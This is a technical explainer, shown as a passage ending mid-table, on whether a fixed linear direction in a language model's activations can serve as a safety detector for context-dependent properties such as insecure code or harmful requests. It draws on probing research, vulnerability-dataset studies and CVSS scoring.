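# Can a Linear Direction Represent Harms That Depend on Context, Such as Insecure Code?

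## What a linear direction is and how it is tested

A large language model turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers, transforms these lists through many layers, and uses the result to predict what text comes next. Interpretability research studies what the numbers encode. One of its most common findings is that a property of a text, such as being in French rather than Spanish, corresponds to a single direction in the space of these lists. This means that a weighted sum of the numbers is high for texts with the property and low for texts without it. Safety researchers would like to use such directions as detectors because calculating a weighted sum adds almost no computation while a model runs.

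Whether code is insecure or a request is harmful depends on the text and also on who might attack, where the code runs and what the person asking intends to do, whereas the language a text is written in depends only on the text. It is unclear whether one fixed direction can track a property that depends on context.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms the field has since adopted. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of numbers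 in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its stream there, which can also be seen as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's stream into another's, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. In the design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, attention is causal. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines this to mean that attention at position *i* draws only on positions up to and including *i*. A token's activation therefore doesn't depend on anything that comes after it. For example, a comment stating that only administrators can call a function can change the activations over the function's tokens if it comes before the function, but not if it comes after.

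The choice of token therefore matters. Many researchers use the last token because its activations can depend on the whole text. Others pool the activations of all tokens, for example by averaging them or by taking the largest value of each coordinate.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a fixed vector $v$ in activation space. To project an activation $h$ onto it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, which gives one score, $v \cdot h$. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as directions.

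Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At its last step, a model has a vector $\lambda$ for the context and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ it might produce, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. Park and colleagues define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and so on are all positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$.

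The log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$, which is a positive multiple of $\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma$. Projecting the context vector $\lambda$ onto $\bar\gamma$ therefore measures which word the model makes more likely, and the same $\bar\gamma$ works for every such pair. To steer the model, one adds a second vector to the context vector, which raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds for unrelated choices, such as "King" over "king". Park and colleagues proved that the two vectors coincide when angles are measured so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

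They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical forms, translations and simple word relations. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. In one steering example, a large enough push along the male-to-female direction changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

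These concepts are very different from insecurity or harm. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that many concepts have no word pairs. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They instead use differences between the activations of whole contrasting prompts. The theory also covers only the final layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this difference.

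The survey separates a strong hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong hypothesis is false. For instance, some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak one is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can always be excluded from the "some". Researchers therefore have to test features one at a time, and the result can depend on exactly how they define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at detecting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but reached 99% when detecting whether the stone belonged to the player about to move.

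### Three claims that look alike

A paper that reports "a direction for X" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a weighted sum recovers X on a particular dataset. Lee and colleagues say that even this claim means little unless it names the model, layer, feature and data.

A stronger claim is that one direction separates the classes in every setting. Each setting can have a direction that separates its classes even if no single direction works in all of them. Suppose that in setting A the texts with the property have a first coordinate of +1 and the rest have −1, and that in setting B the signs are reversed. A probe trained in either setting classifies every text there correctly and every text in the other setting incorrectly. A general safety detector, meaning one fixed readout that flags harm across topics, users and deployments, needs one direction and one threshold that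 work in every setting.

The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Showing that the direction predicts the concept accurately does not establish this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared unconstrained probes with probes confined to the parts of activation space that most influence later computation. The confined probes were slightly less accurate, with a median of 90.4% against 93.8%, but they steered the models better, by a median of 17% for Llama and 118% for Gemma. The unconstrained probes had relied partly on directions that predict the concept but have almost no effect on later computation. This need not be a defect in a detector, since a direction that the model never uses can still sort inputs correctly, but it matters to anyone who wants to change what the model does.

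### Two ways to compute a direction

The simplest method is to subtract the average activation of texts without the property from the average activation of texts with it, which gives the mean-difference direction. The other common method is to train a probe, a small classifier fitted to the activations of a frozen model. A logistic probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ from an activation $h$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The probe is linear because it classifies by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* why researchers accept that restriction: a more powerful classifier might construct the property itself from weak, scattered signals, so its success would reveal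 little about how the model organises the information.

The two methods can give different results. In a simple example, each activation has two numbers. Having the property adds (2, 0) to the activation. An unrelated feature, text length, adds (3, 3) when the text is long and nothing when it is short.

| Text | Property | Length | Activation | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
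| A | present | short | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | absent | short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | present | long | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| D | absent | long | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The activations of the texts with the property average (3.5, 1.5), and those of the texts without it average (1.5, 1.5). The mean difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one. This is exactly the direction in which the property moves an activation. It fails as a detector because text D scores 3 without the property and text A scores only 2 with it, so no threshold separates the classes.

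Logistic regression, by contrast, converges on separable data to the boundary with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth*, whose illustration has the same structure. Here the weights are proportional to (1, −1). Length cancels out, because (3, 3) projects to zero, and a threshold of 1 sorts all four texts correctly. But the weights are a poor guide to what the property does inside the model, because adding (1, −1) to an activation adds the property in full and also removes a third of the effect of length.

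The vector that reads a feature and the vector that writes it are different objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show this through a change of units. Multiplying the second coordinate of every activation by 10 changes the effect of length to (3, 30), but the probe has to become (1, −0.1) to give the same scores.

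Such interference limits linear readouts when one activation contains thousands of features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider $m$ features, added linearly as in the example, of which at most $k$ are active at once. On the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed, but reading every feature with a weighted sum takes close to $k^2 \log m$. A model can therefore store a feature as a direction that a linear probe cannot read cleanly.

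### From scores to decisions

A readout produces scores, which a detector has to turn into decisions. A matched pair is two texts built to be alike except for the property under test. Suppose a readout gives the following scores to six texts in three matched pairs.

| Pair | Text with the property | Text without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The detector flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of texts with the property that it flags, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A threshold of 5 flags two of the three texts with the property and one of the three harmless texts. A threshold of 2 flags all three texts with the property and two harmless texts. A threshold of 8 flags one text with the property and no harmless texts.

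AUROC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table's three positives and three negatives form nine pairs. The positive scoring 9 outscores all three negatives, the one scoring 6 outscores two, and the one scoring 3 outscores one, so AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67.

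Pair ranking compares each positive only with its own partner. Here the positive scores higher in every pair, so pair ranking is 1.0, although no threshold separates the two columns. The mean-difference scores of the four texts above show the same pattern, with pair ranking at 1.0 and AUROC at 0.75. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call ranking the easier task because the score only has to move in the right direction within a pair. A deployed detector usually receives one text at a time, with no partner to compare it to.

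Even a perfect AUROC doesn't determine which threshold to use. If a change of topic or format added 10 to all six scores, both ranking measures would stay the same, but a threshold of 5 would flag everything. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests for this problem by setting a threshold that about 95% of the harmful examples in one dataset exceed, then applying the same threshold to new data.

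### What a high test score can hide

A probe learns whatever separates its training classes. Park and colleagues observe that a probe for French could also learn gender if the French texts in its dataset were mostly about men. The most common shortcut is vocabulary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word patterns alone reach an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data.

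To check whether a probe detects more than wording, researchers can train a second classifier on the text alone and compare the two scores. This classifier usually uses TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight. In a typical case, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty, so chance accuracy is 16.7%. The word-count baseline reached 73% and the activation probe 90%, so wording alone could account for most of the probe's improvement over chance. A harder test uses items whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test a probe for the type of capability a query calls for. The probe kept 79% accuracy on the targeted attribute, against about 62% for text-only baselines. A related control gives each word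 a random label and trains the probe on those labels. If the probe also does well on this task, it has enough capacity to memorise words, and its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the activations represent the property being tested.

Matched pairs address the same problem through the data, since two texts that share a subject and most of their wording leave fewer shortcuts. Length can still be a shortcut if security fixes tend to add lines, because the longer function in a pair will then tend to be the safe one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also match pairs by length. Melo and colleagues keep both members of a pair together in either the training or the test data, so that the probe isn't trained on near-copies of test items.

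Transfer means applying a probe, unchanged, to a kind of data it was not trained on. It is the most direct of the standard checks on whether one direction holds across settings, because a shortcut that works in one dataset often fails in another. Marks and Tegmark train on statements about one topic in one sentence form and test on other topics and forms. A probe that passes may still fail in settings that were not tested.

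Steering tests whether the model uses the direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs and looks for the predicted change in its output, or removes the direction and measures what the model can no longer do. A large enough push along almost any vector will change the output, so comparing directions requires a common scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sizes each push so that every direction shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

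## How security and harm depend on threat model, deployment and intent

Every test of a probe relies on labeled examples, and a person often needs facts that aren't in the text to label code as insecure or a request as harmful.

### Threat model, deployment context and intent

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what must be protected. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) advise people who write internet standards to specify the attacker's information, computing power and control over the system. A threat model should also exclude some attacks, because an attacker with enough determination and resources can break nearly any system.

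The following line of Python computes a hash, a short string that almost always changes if the data changes:

`digest = hashlib.md5(data).hexdigest()`

The line is insecure if `data` is a password and the threat model includes someone who steals the stored hashes. The thief can hash common words until one matches. Rescorla and Korver call this an offline attack and note that passwords are especially vulnerable to it because they tend to be easy to guess. The line uses MD5, a fast hash function, which lets the thief try more guesses per second. It also adds no salt, which is a random value that a program mixes into each password so that equal passwords get different hashes. Without a salt, the thief can test a guess against every account with one calculation.

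Now suppose that `data` is a file and that the program compares its hash with an earlier one to check whether a failing disk has damaged it. The same line is fine here because the threat model contains no attacker. An accidental change has about one chance in $2^{128}$ of leaving the hash the same, and a fast hash is an advantage. The line can become insecure again if an attacker supplies the files. The Python documentation lists MD5 among the algorithms with known collision weaknesses, which let an attacker construct two different files with the same hash.

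Deployment context is where and how a system runs, including its users, permissions and surrounding components. For example, many web programs have a debug endpoint, an address where developers can see the program's internal state or run commands inside it. A developer running the program on a laptop can make it accept connections only from that laptop, so only someone who already has access to the machine can use the endpoint. If the developer copies the program to a public server that accepts connections from anywhere, a stranger can run commands on that server. The code can be identical in both places, because the setting that controls who can connect is often in a separate configuration file. The attacker can also be the same in both cases, but can reach the endpoint only on the server.

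Intent is what the user means to do. Suppose a user gives a model a malicious program and asks which techniques it uses to avoid antivirus software. An incident responder, who investigates break-ins and removes intruders, needs the answer to find other infected machines. An attacker could use the same answer to decide what to improve. The request may include a stated purpose, such as "I'm an incident responder", but an attacker can make the same claim. Intent is also different from authorisation. A security tester who breaks into the wrong company's network by mistake means no harm but has no permission.

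### The harm label as a function

Schwarz writes the dependence as

$$H = h(T, I, C).$$

$T$ is the text of the request, $I$ is the intent behind it and $C$ is the context of use, which includes the user's role, their authorisation and the target. $H$ is the label, harmful or harmless. In the malware example, $T$ is the same for both users but $I$ differs, so $H$ can differ. Schwarz presents this as a conceptual relation and does not estimate $h$ from data. The notation also does not specify how the inputs combine, for example whether their effects are additive.

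Schwarz wrote the formula for requests, but it also applies to code with small changes. $T$ becomes the code under review, and $C$ covers the rest of the program, the deployment context and the threat model. $I$ can mostly be dropped, since attackers can exploit a flaw whether the programmer introduced it by accident or on purpose.

A text can contain cues about its context. If a request mentions written permission from an employer, the mention is part of $T$, but whether the permission exists is part of $C$. The labels in Schwarz's experiments cover only the action that a request expresses, not hidden intent or real authorisation.

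The formula also helps to separate context-dependence from other reasons people may disagree on a label. A label depends on context if $H$ changes when $I$ or $C$ changes while $T$ stays the same, even for judges who know all the facts and apply the same policy.

Whether code is secure can still be vague when the threat model, deployment and intent are all fixed. A password hash should be slow to compute, but there is no exact number of milliseconds at which it becomes slow enough. Reviewers who know everything about the system can still hesitate over a borderline case.

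When people disagree about values, they apply different functions $h$ to the same inputs. Some security researchers would publish working attack code for an unpatched flaw because publication pushes the vendor to fix it, while others would refuse because publication endangers users until then. Both groups may agree on every fact about who will read the code and what those readers will do.

With plain ignorance, the label is definite but the judge doesn't know it. For example, a very long function may write past the end of an array every time it runs without any reviewer noticing. Reading the function more carefully would reveal the flaw, but rereading the MD5 line would not reveal whether `data` is a password. The two problems often occur together, because a reviewer who sees only one function is ignorant of its context. The distinction matters for probes because a probe could in principle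 detect a flaw that reviewers missed if the evidence is in the text.

### How often a function alone is enough

The examples so far were chosen to make the label flip, so they don't show how often context decides the label in real code. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) measured this in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They first surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, shown alone, contains a vulnerability.

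Risse and colleagues then took 100 functions labelled as vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, which consist mainly of C code from open-source projects. The datasets' builders had labelled a function vulnerable if a security fix later changed it. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking the 300 functions against the fixes and any published vulnerability reports. They found that only 151 were the source of a vulnerability. Many of the others had been changed only because the real fix, elsewhere in the program, required it.

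The researchers needed information from outside each of the 151 functions to tell that it was vulnerable. They sorted the functions by what information was missing.

| Missing information | Functions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What another function does | 73 | 48% | Linux wireless code can overflow a buffer, depending on what a separate search function returns |
| Which arguments callers pass | 64 | 42% | A machine-learning library divides by a number that the caller supplies |
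| Global variables and macros | 9 | 6% | A setting decides whether the compiler includes the faulty line at all |
| Type declarations | 3 | 2% | A multiplication overflows only if each menu item takes up enough memory |
| Execution environment | 2 | 1% | A flaw may appear only if a certain file exists on the user's machine |

The machine-learning example is a function from TensorFlow Lite that splits an array into equal parts. It receives the number of parts as an argument, `num_splits`, and checks that the array's size is divisible by it. That check divides by `num_splits`, so the program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. An attacker who can get a zero to this line can crash the program at will, but the same code is harmless if every caller rejects zero first.

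In the reverse test, Risse and colleagues took 90 functions labelled secure, 30 from each dataset, and tried to invent a reasonable context in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. For the function `HTTP_Clone`, for instance, they wrote a small program around it in which it tries to read from a null pointer and crashes.

The first result is stronger than the second. The 151 vulnerable functions come from real programs with real fixes. The two researchers also agreed on 98% of functions when they independently judged whether context was necessary, so the result doesn't depend on borderline judgments. They agreed less often, on 82%, about whether a function was the source of a vulnerability. The 82 secure functions became vulnerable only in invented programs, which are easy to write in C because many functions crash if they receive a null pointer. The second result shows that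 a function's text alone doesn't guarantee its safety, but it doesn't measure how often such contexts occur.

The labels also depend partly on convention. A missing check could often be added either in the function or in the code that calls it. In those cases, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable. A different convention would have moved the label to other code without changing the program's security.

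If the functions lack the necessary information, the high scores in published work need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone and compared its F1 score with that of the best published systems. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. The classifier scored 0.86 on BigVul, where the best system scored 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best scored 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, against 0.48, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the best system's score there. The comparison doesn't prove that the published systems relied on vocabulary, but a probe trained on BigVul or Devign could score well by relying on it.

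Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* while building PrimeVul, a dataset of about 7,000 vulnerable and 229,000 harmless functions with more accurate labels. They write that judging a function alone "may be asking an impossible question" and that even a human would find it difficult. Whether a function is vulnerable generally depends on whether other code has already cleaned its inputs, how the program will use its outputs and what the rest of the system guarantees, so better labels don't remove the problem. PrimeVul still presents functions one at a time, but it records the code change each function came from, so researchers can recover the surrounding program.

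### Severity scores that depend on the environment

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, formally takes context into account. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the standard. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a product's maker or a third party normally sets the Base metrics, which describe qualities of the flaw that stay constant across users, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. The organisation that uses the product can then set the Environmental metrics, because it knows how it has deployed the product and the maker may not.

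Environmental metrics let an organisation replace a Base value with one that fits its own systems. If it keeps a machine on a network with no connection to the internet, it can change the attack route from "network" to "adjacent", which means the attacker must be on the same local network. A replacement can also raise the severity, for example when a function normally requires administrator rights but the organisation grants those rights to everyone without a login. The organisation can also record how much it would suffer from a leak, altered data or an outage. If it provides none of this information, the calculation assumes the most severe values.

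FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device and has a Base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if the firewall is combined with a system that recognises and blocks the attack. It falls to 8.6 if users can reach the device only from its own console. The guide treats a web server that accepts connections only from its own machine the same way, and this case is close to the debug endpoint on a laptop.

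These changes are modest because an attacker who gets in still gains full control. CVSS also rates flaws that somebody has already accepted as vulnerabilities, so it is evidence that severity depends partly on the environment, but weaker evidence that the yes-or-no label of "vulnerable" does. Risse and colleagues tested that second question directly.

Severity can also change over time while the code and its deployment stay the same. A separate Threat metric lowers the score if nobody has reported an attack or published attack code. Without this information, the score is the same as if attackers already had a working method, although according to the guide only 3–5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits.

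### Code that is insecure everywhere

One objection is that some code is insecure under every realistic threat model, so its label should not depend on context. Risse and colleagues explain that specialists in static analysis, which examines programs without running them, already distinguish manifest bugs from latent ones. A manifest bug is present whatever the calling code does, while a latent bug appears only when the calling code meets particular conditions. For example, a function that reserves space for ten numbers and always writes to the twentieth has a manifest bug.

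Such code exists, but it seems to be rare among the vulnerabilities that projects fix. None of the 151 functions could be identified as vulnerable from its own text alone. If they are treated as one random sample, fewer than about 2% of the vulnerabilities in these datasets are context-free, with 95% confidence. One likely reason is that, before software ships, ordinary testing catches bugs that appear on every run. The figure may not hold for other languages or for untested code that a model has just written.

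The security of some code depends on context even when the code looks insecure everywhere. For example, an administrator password written directly into a test suite may unlock only a temporary database that a script deletes a minute later.

A defender of the objection could instead fix the context by convention, as FIRST does for Base scores. Assessors assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the system and, if an attack requires a particular configuration, that the system has it. A detector could target this worst-case label. But if every possible caller counts, the 82 functions that Risse and colleagues made vulnerable are insecure too, and the label barely distinguishes secure code from insecure code. FIRST therefore specifies a *reasonable* worst case, and assessors need to know how people typically deploy the product to judge what is reasonable.

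The objection is stronger for larger inputs. If a detector sees a whole program in which a login form passes passwords to MD5, the input shows what the hash is for. The program is then insecure under any threat model that includes theft of the stored hashes. Risse and colleagues suggest that missing context may be less of a problem for files and modules than for functions, but they did not test this.

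Comparing two versions of a function also depends less on context than judging one version alone. If a programmer makes the TensorFlow Lite function reject zero before it divides, the new version is at least as safe against this crash whoever calls it. A readout could rank the fixed function as safer than the original without any information about callers, but that information is needed to determine whether the original is vulnerable in a given program. This is another reason why a readout that ranks pairs of code well may not be a good detector.

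### Stated, inferable and absent context

What an experiment can show about a probe depends on whether the probe's input contains the context. Researchers can include that context with a function in one experiment and omit it for the same function in another.

With **stated context**, the input includes the fact that decides the label. For example, a prompt can specify that a server is public before showing the code, or a Python programmer can pass `usedforsecurity=False` to a hash function to declare that the hash is not used for security. Because the model has this information, an experiment can test whether one fixed direction combines it correctly with the rest of the text. The stated context may be false, since a programmer can pass the same argument when hashing passwords for storage.

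**Inferable context** is context that the input gives clues to but does not state. If the MD5 line sits inside a function called `save_password`, it is almost certainly used on passwords. A model may also have relevant knowledge from training. The Linux wireless code in the table depends on a function called `cfg80211_find_vendor_ie`, and a model trained on the Linux source might know what that function does. A model may therefore be able to infer some of the 73 vulnerabilities that depend on another function, although their text alone was not enough for the two researchers. Inference can go wrong in unusual cases. For example, a model that associates debug endpoints with developers' laptops would misjudge the one on a public server.

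When the context is absent, the same input occurs with different labels, and nothing in it indicates which label applies. Examples are the MD5 line on its own and the question about antivirus software without a stated purpose. Identical inputs produce identical activations, so every readout gives them the same score. Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector could decline to answer in such cases, although on their sample it would have declined for every vulnerable function. They also propose that a system could output the condition that makes a function vulnerable, such as `num_splits` being zero, which someone with access to the rest of the program could check.

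## When a fixed direction can track a changing context

The MD5 line is insecure in one program and harmless in another, while a direction is a list of numbers that never changes. This suggests a short argument against using directions to detect insecure code:

1. Whether code is insecure varies with context.
2. A direction does not vary with context.
3. Therefore, no direction can represent whether code is insecure.

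Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A detector compares a threshold with the score $v \cdot h$, and the activation $h$ can depend on everything the model has read so far. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations for the same code after two different descriptions of its deployment, the scores differ by

$$v \cdot h_1 - v \cdot h_2 = v \cdot (h_1 - h_2).$$

This is zero only if the change of context doesn't move the activation along $v$. Similarly, a bathroom scale has fixed markings, but its reading depends on who is standing on it.

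Privacy is a real example, since a secret that is fine to tell a close friend may be wrong to pass on to a stranger. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, built 500 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair involve the same person and information but differ in who receives the information and on what terms. Each scenario ends with a request to judge whether sharing is appropriate, and the readout uses the last token. Projecting onto one direction separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing with an AUROC above 0.90 in the deeper layers of four models, compared to 0.53 in early layers.

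The scenarios come from templates, so the words that describe the recipient could account for part of this score. Template wording is a harder explanation to support on ConfAIde, a separate privacy benchmark, where a logistic probe trained only on these scenarios reached an AUROC of up to 0.84. A logistic probe computes one weighted sum of the activations, so it also relies on a single direction. The direction from the first experiment reached only 0.43 on ConfAIde, and Wang and colleagues conclude that privacy is not a single direction, but the low score shows only that they picked a poor one. They subtracted the average difference between paired activations, then used the axis along which the remaining differences vary most. The average they subtracted is the mean-difference direction, so their method discards an obvious candidate.

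### Four conditions for success

A fixed direction can track a property that depends on context if four conditions hold:

1. The input contains the context that decides the label, or enough clues to infer it.
2. The context comes before the token whose activation the detector reads.
3. The model combines the context with the content.
4. The model writes the result into the activation in the same way in every context.

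Because attention is causal, a detector that reads the last token of the code misses any context that follows it. Averaging over all tokens only partly solves this. With 200 tokens of code followed by 10 tokens of context, at most 10 of the 210 activations in the average can reflect the context. Putting the context first or reading a token after both is safer.

A model can also process the context without combining it with the content. Its activations might record that a server is public and that its code has a debug endpoint, but not that the endpoint is dangerous because the server is public. For some properties this doesn't matter, because a weighted sum of the two facts is enough to detect them.

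What it means to write the result "in the same way" can be made precise. Let $b_k$ be the activation of a harmless text in context $k$, and let $u_k$ be the vector that harm adds to it there. If we ignore all other variation, a direction $v$ and a threshold $\tau$ work in every context if

$$v \cdot b_k \le \tau < v \cdot b_k + v \cdot u_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A fixed direction can work even when the vectors $u_k$ differ. If harm adds (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the direction (1, 1) registers an increase of 1 in both. But if harm adds (1, 0) in one context and (−1, 0) in another, no direction registers an increase in both. The starting points $b_k$ also matter, because a single threshold fails if mentioning a public server raises every score by more than harm does.

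*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction could score factual answers higher than nonfactual ones at the start of a conversation and lower by the end, though only for questions on the conversation's subject.

### When a sum is enough

Let $a$ be 1 if a program has a certain weakness and 0 if it doesn't. Let $c$ be 1 if the threat model includes an attacker who could exploit the weakness and 0 if it doesn't. For example, $a$ could stand for storing passwords as unsalted MD5 hashes and $c$ for an attacker who could steal the hashes. The program is insecure only if $a$ and $c$ are both 1.

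Suppose the activation contains $a$ and $c$ along two separate directions. A linear readout can then compute any weighted sum of them, including $a + c$. This score is 2 if the program has the weakness and faces the threat, 1 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. A threshold of 1.5 gives the right answer in all four cases. A fixed direction can therefore track a label that depends on context, and the model only has to represent both facts.

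This works because the weakness never makes the program safer, whatever the threat. Detailed logging, by contrast, can make a program more or less safe depending on the threat. Logs often contain personal data and passwords that users typed into the wrong field, so keeping them is a risk if attackers can read them. But if a dishonest employee might alter records, others need the logs to find out.

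Let $a$ be 1 if the program keeps detailed logs. Let $c$ be 1 if the threat is an attacker who reads the logs, and 0 if it is an employee who can't read or change the logs but might tamper with records. If the activation is a sum of one term for $a$ and one for $c$, then the score along any direction is $\alpha a + \gamma c$ plus a constant, which we can absorb into the threshold $\tau$. A correct detector has to satisfy four inequalities, one for each combination of $a$ and $c$.

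| Detailed logs ($a$) | Threat ($c$) | Label | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (1) | attacker reads logs (1) | insecure | $\alpha + \gamma > \tau$ |
| no (0) | employee tampers (0) | insecure | $0 > \tau$ |
| yes (1) | employee tampers (0) | secure | $\alpha \le \tau$ |
| no (0) | attacker reads logs (1) | secure | $\gamma \le \tau$ |

Adding the requirements for the insecure cases gives $\alpha + \gamma > 2\tau$, but adding those for the secure cases gives $\alpha + \gamma \le 2\tau$. They can't both be true, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

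Accuracy can make this failure look mild. If the four cases are equally common, the score $a + c$ with a threshold of 1.5 misclassifies only the program without logs that faces a tampering employee, so it is 75% accurate. But its AUROC is 0.5, as is the AUROC of every other weighted sum of $a$ and $c$. The two insecure cases have the same average score as the two secure cases, so one pair of scores always lies between the other two. An insecure case therefore outscores a secure one in exactly half of the comparisons.

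The problem disappears if the activation also contains the product $ac$. The score

$$2ac - a - c$$

is 0 in both insecure cases and −1 in both secure cases, so a threshold of −0.5 is always right. The readout is still a weighted sum with fixed weights. It now has a third quantity to add up, and that quantity is 1 only when the program keeps logs and attackers can read them.

A model can easily compute this product. Once attention has copied $c$ to the token that holds $a$, a single feed-forward unit can output $\max(0, a + c - 1)$, which equals $ac$ when $a$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1. The Othello model that Lee and colleagues describe seems to have learned something with the same structure, since a stone belongs to the player about to move if their colors match. If a model hasn't computed the product, a nonlinear readout can compute it instead. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues,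 2025) adds weighted products of activation coordinates to a linear probe.

### Finding the right direction

Even if the right direction exists, training may not find it. Suppose every training example has a threat model in which attackers read the logs. Then $c$ is always 1 and $ac$ always equals $a$, so a probe can fit the labels with either one. It might split its weight evenly and compute $a + ac$, which is 2 for programs with logs and 0 for programs without them. This probe is perfect on its training data. But when the threat is a tampering employee, $ac$ is 0 and the score is $a$. The probe then wrongly rates programs with logs as riskier, even though it could have computed the correct score, $2ac - a - c$, from the same activations.

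Neuroscientists use a test that detects this problem. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques a colour followed by a shape. Blue with a square and green with a diamond each predicted a reward, and the other two combinations did not. This rule has the same structure as the logging example. The test trains a linear decoder to predict the reward from neural activity on blue trials only, then applies it to green trials. Every rewarded blue trial has a square, so a decoder that has learned to detect squares will be wrong on every green trial.

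Wójcik and colleagues first tried the test on two groups of simulated neurons. In one group, each neuron responded to a random mixture of colour, shape and their combination. A decoder trained on all the trials could read the combination, but a decoder trained on one colour performed at chance on the other. In the other group, the neurons responded strongly only to the combination, and a decoder trained on one colour worked equally well on the other. The macaques' neurons initially resembled the first group, but came to resemble the second as the animals learned the rule. When the researchers introduced new stimuli, the activity for old and new stimuli became aligned along a shared axis.

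If a probe is highly accurate on a test set that mixes contexts from its training data, that is evidence that the language model combines context and content. Testing whether the model represents the result in a consistent way requires contexts that were left out of the probe's training data.

### Many weaknesses and many threats

Real programs can have many weaknesses and face several threats at once. Let $a_i$ be 1 if weakness $i$ is present and $c_j$ be 1 if the threat model includes threat $j$. A simple measure of risk is

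$$r = \sum_j c_j \Big( \beta_j + \sum_i M_{ij} a_i \Big),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is how much weakness $i$ adds to the risk from threat $j$ and $\beta_j$ is the risk from threat $j$ when no weakness is present. The following values extend the logging example. A program counts as insecure if $r$ is above 0.5.

| | Thief copies the server's files | Employee alters records | Stranger connects over the internet |
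|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed logs | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Passwords stored as unsalted MD5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Debug endpoint open to everyone | 0 | 0 | +1 |
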